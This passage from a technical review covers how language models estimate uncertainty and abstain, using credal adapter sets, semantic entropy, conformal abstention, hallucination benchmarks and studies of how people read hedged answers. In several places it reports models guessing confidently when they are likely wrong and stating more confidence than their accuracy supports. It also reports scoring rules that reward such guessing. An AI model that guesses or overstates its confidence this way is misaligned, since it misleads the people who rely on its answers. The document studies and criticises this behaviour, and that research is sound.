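Averaging the adapters did at least as well as the credal score on two of the three datasets. The credal score did better on CoQA, but most of its lead came from Qwen. For Gemma and Llama the difference was half a percentage point, or one of the 200 questions answered.

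The larger lead over the base model and semantic entropy comes partly from training, because the adapters had trained on each dataset while those two methods used the unmodified base model. On TriviaQA with a passage, the unmodified Gemma scored 71%, a method built around a single adapter scored 90%, and the average of five adapters scored 92%. One round of fine-tuning therefore accounts for most of the gain there.

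The credal method is also slow. On CoQA, it took 7 to 12 seconds per question to search for answers and another 5 to 12 seconds to compare their meanings. Semantic entropy with 16 samples took 2 to 3 seconds. Multiple-choice questions need only one pass through each adapter.

### Models that the set leaves out

The credal set in this method is the spread of five adapters, with no likelihood threshold to exclude those that fit the data badly. A single badly fitting adapter can therefore block an answer. The set may also miss an adapter that was never trained but would fit just as well and disagree with the five. Manchingal and colleagues describe the system as answering only when no plausible fine-tuning would prefer another answer, but the experiments support only the claim that five particular fine-tunings agreed.

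The researchers acknowledge that five adapters are too few and that the intervals are probably too narrow. They grouped the multiple-choice questions by confidence and checked whether each group's accuracy fell within its average interval. It did in 24 of 30 groups. In the other six, accuracy was below the interval, so the adapters were overconfident. Adding adapters can only widen an interval. With Llama on CoQA, the share of questions on which a single first token dominated fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five.

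A developer could easily add a likelihood threshold and drop the adapters whose relative likelihood on the same training answers is too low. This would give "plausible" a definite meaning and remove badly fitted adapters, but it would not find plausible adapters that are missing from the set.

### Errors that the adapters share

All five adapters modify the same base model, so they may repeat its mistakes, and Manchingal and colleagues concede that such errors can survive even full agreement. For Qwen on ARC-Challenge, the most confident group held about 405 questions, and 6% of the answers were wrong, so all five adapters gave the same wrong answer a probability of at least 80% on roughly 24 questions. The results don't establish whether these errors came from the base model. The researchers did not run a direct test, which would check whether adapters on one base model agree on wrong answers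 more often than adapters on different base models do.

Research on adapter ensembles gives reason to expect their members to be similar. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) warns that starting from the same pretrained weights makes the members strongly correlated, and that regularisation can add to this. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) pulls its five adapters toward the pretrained model, treating it as a prior. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), spreading the adapters further apart at the start improved uncertainty estimates up to a point, after which both the estimates and accuracy got worse.

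The most relevant measurement comes from a different field. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained a large pool of adapted models to predict brain activity. It found that changing the seed, adapter size, choice of layers or subset of training data added little useful diversity, while changing the model's architecture added more. The five credal adapters differ mostly in ways that added little diversity in that study.

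Preference training that all the adapters inherited can also make them unanimous for reasons unrelated to evidence. The Gemma adapters committed to an answer on 97% of 250 harmful requests, always a refusal, and on 38% of harmless requests. Manchingal and colleagues rightly treat a confident refusal as a correct use of the rule.

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 13% for random choice. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer or an architecture each added about seven percentage points to the rate. More accurate models also shared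 more errors, even when they came from different developers, so the problem may grow as models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared bias than they look, because each error is the forecast minus an outcome that is the same for all three models. If half the events happen and two models' forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86 without any shared bias. Counting how often models give the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues did, is a better test.

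### Agreement among sampled answers

To measure semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. This requires no adapters or training. If 12 of 16 samples mean one thing and the other four mean another, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If all 16 mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 and the system answers.

The method therefore fails when a model is consistently wrong. A model that gives the same false answer 95% of the time will produce 16 matching samples in 44% of attempts. In the credal experiments, semantic entropy was zero on most questions, so no cut-off could lower its answer rate to that of the credal rule. Semantic entropy detected Gemma's errors on CoQA with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the base model's first-token entropy and 0.84 for the credal lower probability.

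Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a comparison with other models:

disagreement = average similarity among a model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and those of other models

If a model repeats one false answer, its answers have a similarity of 1 to each other. If their average similarity to other models' answers is 0.3, the disagreement of 0.7 makes the error visible. The experiment used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from five developers, on ten tasks. With two samples from each model instead of ten from one, the combined score was better for ranking errors and deciding when to abstain. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the models disagreed significantly more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The gain was largest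 for tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions.

Hamidieh and colleagues also point out that the measure fails when the models are nearly identical, because each model's answers are then as similar to the other models' answers as to its own, however wrong they are. Adapters on one base model carry this risk. A credal set built from different model families would reduce it, but its members would no longer be rival fits to one dataset.

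### Conformal abstention

A developer can also set the cut-off for answering with held-out questions, a method called conformal abstention. It works with any confidence score, including semantic entropy or a credal lower probability. The developer runs the system on n questions with known answers and picks the lowest cut-off at which

(number of wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

If new questions are exchangeable with the held-out ones, the system will answer at most a fraction δ of them wrongly, on average. With 199 held-out questions and δ = 5%, the system may answer at most nine of the held-out questions wrongly.

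Like other conformal guarantees, this one applies to the average over all questions, including those the system doesn't answer, so a system that answers only 20% of questions can meet a 5% error limit while a quarter of its answers are wrong. Manchingal and colleagues note that their rule has no such guarantee and suggest calibrating its intervals as future work.

### Probability ranges stated by the model

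Most users of commercial models can't train adapters or see token probabilities, but they can ask the model for a range. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to give each possible answer a lower and an upper probability. A program repeats the request until the lower probabilities add up to at most 1. They measure ignorance as one minus that sum, which Cohen and colleagues use as the probability of asking a person.

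The researchers first tried this on an artificial puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to infer how a rule transforms strings of letters. The ranges narrowed as the prompt included more examples and stayed about the same when the examples were made noisier, which is how a measure of ignorance should behave. The single number the model gave for its confidence did not track the fall in its errors.

The advantage on real questions was smaller. Across three datasets, the score from stated ranges detected GPT-5's wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.801, against 0.797 for a single stated confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 0.743 and 0.697. Each test used 200 questions and five runs, so the 0.004 difference for GPT-5 is negligible. Asking for ranges took about the same resources as asking for one number.

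A single model generates these ranges as text, without drawing on a collection of plausible models. The AUROC results also do not show that a stated range of 50% to 70% contains the right probability. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for 95% intervals around population statistics such as smoking rates. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Verbal expressions of uncertainty have a similar weakness, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to them than people do.

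Conformal prediction raised the intervals' success rate to nearly 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues divided each held-out miss by the width of the stated interval and used these ratios to stretch new intervals. With at most 30 held-out questions per dataset, a 95% target requires using the largest ratio. If a model had once answered "20%, between 18% and 22%" when the truth was 36%, its miss would be four times the interval's width, and every new interval would have to extend at least four times its stated width on each side. This corrects the overconfidence on average, but one bad miss can make all the intervals too wide to be useful.

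### Why models answer when they should abstain

All these methods apply an external rule for abstaining because models do not abstain reliably by themselves. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) studied how that failure arises inside the network. They compared the score of the highest-scoring first token that begins an answer with that of the highest-scoring one that begins an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". The difference is the commit–abstain margin, and its sign matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

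The study covered ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about which questions were answerable. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models answered them.

A network computes the margin by adding up contributions from many components. To find the important ones, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also applied pressure to open every gate, and then to close every gate, and found that a median of 5% of components resisted. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. The researchers conclude that the push to answer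 builds up first and that the later push to abstain is often too weak to reverse it.

According to the study's derivation, training closes a gate when its component favours answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the study labels those components as promoting abstention. Strengthening them up to threefold cut wrongly given answers from 30% to 20% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. The word "correction" may therefore be too generous, since this looks like a general push toward abstaining rather than better judgement about when to abstain.

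The practical result doesn't depend on this interpretation. The researchers trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the selected components. In 81% of cases it decided correctly whether to answer, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. Its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.78 for the margin, so changing the margin's cut-off could not have matched it. An earlier classifier that uses the network's full internal state reached an AUROC of 0.84, which suggests that most of the gain comes from using internal information of any kind. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than chance. On two new datasets, the small classifier still improved accuracy by about seven points.

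This matters for a credal rule, which uses only the final probabilities, after the contributions have been added up. If the contributions towards answering prevail in all five adapters and the adapters produce the same made-up answer, the rule commits to it. Also reading the components could catch some of these cases, but the study did not test wrong answers to answerable questions, the errors measured in the credal experiments. Reading components also requires access to the network's internals and labelled examples of unanswerable questions, and people who use a commercial model through a chat window have neither.

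## Evidence from use: released models and the people who read their answers

People who use a commercial model through a chat window see only its answers, so they learn of its uncertainty only if the answers include it. Released models differ widely in how readily they express uncertainty, and people don't always make good use of it.

### How often released models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each response counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the main result is

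net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and abstaining costs nothing. The test also has a measure of guessing, which the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" reasoning effort and the Google models at "high", which was the highest setting available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues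 to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon.

The results page for the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, makes it possible to work out how many of all the questions each model got wrong. In this table, the accuracy of Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 and the shares of wrong answers follow from the published figures:

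| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |

A model with a hallucination rate of 50% can be wrong in fewer than half of its answers. When Opus 5.5 commits to an answer, it is wrong about one time in five, compared with one in 14 for Carbon and one in 25 for Argon. Out of every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gets about 7 more right than Carbon does, but also about 13 more wrong. It is the better choice of the two only if the harm from a wrong answer is at most a little over half the benefit from a right one. Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right and guesses the most, and its net score is the same as that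 of Argon, which declines or only partly answers half the questions.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40, so its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of those 40, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10. Its rate rises to 50%, although it makes no more errors than before. This effect explains part of the increase from Argon to Carbon. But Carbon's wrong answers also rose from about 2% to 5% of all questions, so it took more risks as well.

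Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess when the model does not know, but some wrong answers aren't guesses, and the grading doesn't separate the two. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time, with no sign of doubt for an abstention rule to detect. The models also answer without tools, while many commercial products can search the web, so the rates don't show how often people get false answers in daily use.

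A company's own hallucination rate may measure something different from an outside evaluator's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 50%. The gap is so large that OpenAI's figure and Artificial Analysis's cannot be based on both the same denominator and the same kind of questions. A buyer who compares one company's figure with another's could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

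Training can reduce guessing. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version of the test, and less than a year later Argon had a rate of 4% on the current version. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, but this should affect the rate very little, because the rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly.

### Why ordinary scores reward guessing

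In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that language models guess partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a random date and no chance if it admits ignorance. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains, so developers who select models by their scores will favor those that guess.

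The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score of an answer that is right with probability p is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. With a penalty of 1, the random birthday has an expected score of about −0.99, so abstaining is better. AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to t = 0.5, which is also roughly the threshold at which the credal rule of Manchingal and colleagues commits to an answer.

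OpenAI published an example of the problem alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks two points higher on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions.

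The paper traces many of the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model is expected, under the paper's assumptions, to get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The data provide little evidence for these answers, so a good credal set would be wide for them. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but not if the developer chooses between versions by a score that treats abstentions as errors.

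Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar argument when it launched its test. Its overall ranking now includes a reward for not guessing, though a small one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Let n be the share of questions that a model does not get right and h its hallucination rate. Answering one more question then raises the expected index only if the answer is right with probability

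p > 1 / (1 + 2n − h)

This cut-off is 0.58 for Carbon and 0.84 for Opus 5.5. The more a model knows, the fewer questions are in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so each new error raises the rate more. Opus 5.5 therefore has to be more cautious to do well on this part of the index than on the net score, and it would probably gain by abstaining more.

Other parts of the index still reward guesses. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions with a weight of 10%, checks only whether the answer matches the reference. A separate legal benchmark that the firm runs with the company Harvey gives zero to any document that contains a material invented fact, however good the rest is. Harvey had found that legal experts choosing between two otherwise thorough documents cared a great deal about hallucinations. But a task that the model abandons also scores zero, so a model that doubts its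 sources loses nothing on this score by trying anyway.

Google and OpenAI release models into the same market, and outsiders rank them on the same benchmarks, yet the rate is 4% for Argon and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the difference must therefore come from the developers' choices rather than from scoring.

These tests also do little to reward a shortlist of answers. If a grader marks "either 1912 or 1913" as partly correct, the answer adds nothing to the net score, just like a refusal. The utility u65 would give it 0.65 if one of the years is right. A developer who wanted models to list the answers that remain plausible, instead of giving one answer or none, would need a different test.

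### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a section on expressing uncertainty. The 2025 version ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

This order rules out scores that treat a refusal and an error as equal, but it doesn't determine when a model should abstain, because that also depends on how far apart the outcomes are scored. Penalties of 1 and 9 for a wrong answer are both consistent with the order, but the confidence needed to answer is 50% with the first and 90% with the second. A model that guesses on most of the questions it can't answer might therefore be following the guideline with a small penalty for errors, or failing to follow it.

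Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when it matters and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Taken literally, a model could meet this standard by reporting a single honest probability, which doesn't distinguish a 50% for the tested coin from a 50% for the untested one. A user given only that number couldn't tell whether looking further would help.

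A guideline also works only as well as training implements it. AA-Omniscience may count both hedged and confident wrong answers as incorrect, so Claude Opus 5.5's wrong answers there don't prove that it breaks the guideline. A test of the guideline would have to compare how confident answers sound with how often answers that sound that confident are right.

### Shortlists in the hands of people

Most experiments on how people use information about a model's uncertainty have shown them prediction sets, the shortlists that conformal methods produce. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, found that people who saw such sets did better than people who saw only the model's top answer. Some sets were too long to be helpful, so they also tried a system that left certain cases to the person without a suggestion and gave shorter lists for the rest.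 In an experiment, 120 participants found those shorter lists more useful.

Comparing a list with the top answer alone can't show why the list helps, because a longer list contains the right answer more often whether or not its length is informative. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues controlled for this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), a preregistered randomised trial in which people classified images, judged the sentiment of texts and labelled names in sentences. One group saw conformal sets, which are short for easy cases and long for hard ones. Another saw lists of a fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. The group with conformal sets was more accurate, so varying the length from case to case does help.

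That advantage could arise in two ways. People may read a long list as a warning and look more carefully, or they may just benefit from having fewer wrong options on the easy cases, which requires no understanding of uncertainty. The difference matters for a system meant to flag doubt, because only the first explanation suggests that people would take notice of a wide credal set.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports less favourable results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues ran a large online experiment that compared conformal sets with the model's top answer and with its top few answers. On easy images, people shown conformal sets were no more accurate than the other participants, and sometimes less accurate. Conformal sets, especially small ones, gave some advantage on out-of-distribution images.

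The finding is encouraging because warnings matter most when inputs are unfamiliar. But the theory gives the least support for these inputs, because conformal guarantees don't extend to them. A short list for an unfamiliar image helps when it includes the correct answer, but there is no guarantee that it usually will.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez had 2,751 people classify noisy photographs with the help of prediction sets. In one version, people had to choose an answer from the set, and in another they could also choose one outside it. They did better when they had to choose from the set. Apparently, they went outside it more often when it contained the right answer than when it didn't.

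Under the strict version, choosing the set size is a trade-off that depends on the person as well as the model. Suppose a long list contains the right answer 98% of the time and a person picks it out in 80% of those cases, while a shorter list contains it 94% of the time and the person picks it out in 90% of those cases. The person is then right 78% of the time with the long list and 85% with the short one. The shorter list is better despite its lower coverage, which testing the model alone would not reveal. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore look for the best setting by observing how well people do with different sets. If people are to act on a credal predictor's sets, its threshold α probably needs to be chosen the same way.

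When people must choose from a set that omits the right answer, those who would have found it unaided are forced to get it wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) reports a trade-off between avoiding this harm and raising average accuracy. Average accuracy may be all that matters in a photo-labelling task, but not to a doctor who must reject a correct diagnosis because it is missing from a list, or to the patient.

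### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

Credal methods widen a set to make it more likely to contain the truth. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. One of their questions concerned US federal spending on education in a past year, which was $22.5 billion. Given the truth and two estimates, "$18 to $20 billion" and "$20 to $40 billion", most people preferred the first.

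They explain such choices with a cost that rises with both error and width. If t is the truth, m the midpoint of the estimate and g its width,

cost = |t − m| / g + a · ln(g)

where a is how much the person cares about precision. (Yaniv and Foster write it as α, but it has nothing to do with the threshold for plausible models.) The narrow estimate has m = 19 and g = 2, so its cost is 1.75 + 0.69a. The wide one has m = 30 and g = 20, so its cost is 0.375 + 3.00a. The narrow estimate is preferable for anyone whose a is above about 0.6.

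This may be reasonable. An estimate of $18 to $20 billion misses the truth by only $2.5 billion, and it gives a better idea of the amount than a range that extends to $40 billion. Coverage counts every miss the same, however close it is. Similarly, if the true probability is 0.56, most people would find an interval of [0.50, 0.55] more useful than [0, 1].

The finding is more worrying for a product that has to attract users. Yaniv and Foster's participants knew the right answer when they judged the estimates, but users of a deployed system usually don't, and they see how wide an interval is long before they find out whether it was right. If people favour narrow intervals even when they can see the error, a company that follows its users' ratings has a reason to raise α and report sets that are too small.

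### Hedged answers from language models

Language models usually express doubt in words, and there is better evidence on how this affects people. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They seemed to do better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

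So expressing doubt can improve people's decisions, but a small change in wording affects how much. This is a problem for any system that translates the width of a credal set into a sentence, because two phrases that a programmer considers equivalent may lead people to rely on the same answer to different degrees.

Hedging helps only if models hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the models' confident answers were wrong. In experiments, people relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the models marked them as certain. People therefore treat a plain statement much like a confident one, even when the model is uncertain.

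Zhou and colleagues also examined human preference datasets that developers use for training, and found that raters were biased against texts that express uncertainty. This is the same preference for narrow estimates, and training on it can push a model toward confident wording without changing the information the model has, just as preference training can raise the probability of "yes" without new evidence.

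People also become more confident in a model's answers because of features unrelated to accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. This suggests that displaying uncertainty can help people judge answers if it is based on a good signal, which credal methods are meant to supply.

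### Ranges of probability

The studies of prediction sets support using credal sets to produce shortlists. They give much less support for showing people probability ranges, because a shortlist does not show whether the doubt comes from chance or from ignorance.

People already treat these two kinds of doubt differently, before any system points out the difference. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls, like the tested coin, and one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, like the untested coin. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and later experiments have repeatedly found the same preference. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, because if red is less likely than 50%, black must be more likely.

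It is less clear whether people handle such ranges well. As with the coins, someone who must bet at once and can choose the colour gains nothing by avoiding the unknown urn. Showing "between 20% and 80%" might therefore lead some people to reject an option that is no worse than the alternative.

People's response to a range can also depend on its source. Michael Smithson found in *Conflict Aversion* (1999) that people tend to prefer two sources that agree on a vague estimate to two that give precise but conflicting ones. A screen could show an ensemble whose members give 20% and 80% either as one range or as two disagreeing models. People may trust the second display less, even though the interval is the same.

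A system that admits ignorance may lose its users' trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. Participants read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the number might be higher or lower reduced it more. The ranges described ignorance about a fixed fact, so the result bears on epistemic uncertainty, but they were ranges of quantities, not probabilities.

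The closest thing to a large test of probability ranges comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities IPCC statements conveyed. People tended to read the words as less extreme than the official definitions, but their readings were closer when the numerical range appeared beside the word. A credal system that reports ranges in words would probably be understood better if it also printed the numbers. The study measured whether people understood the ranges, not whether they made better decisions with them.

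An experiment on decisions could use the near tie and the wide overlap, the two predictions that gave the same shortlist of A and B. Participants would see either the shortlist or the ranges, and could pay for expert advice before they answered. The advice is almost worthless in the near tie but valuable in the wide overlap. If people who saw ranges bought advice mainly in the wide overlap, and people who saw shortlists bought it equally in both cases, the width of a credal set would have given them information that a list of answers could not.
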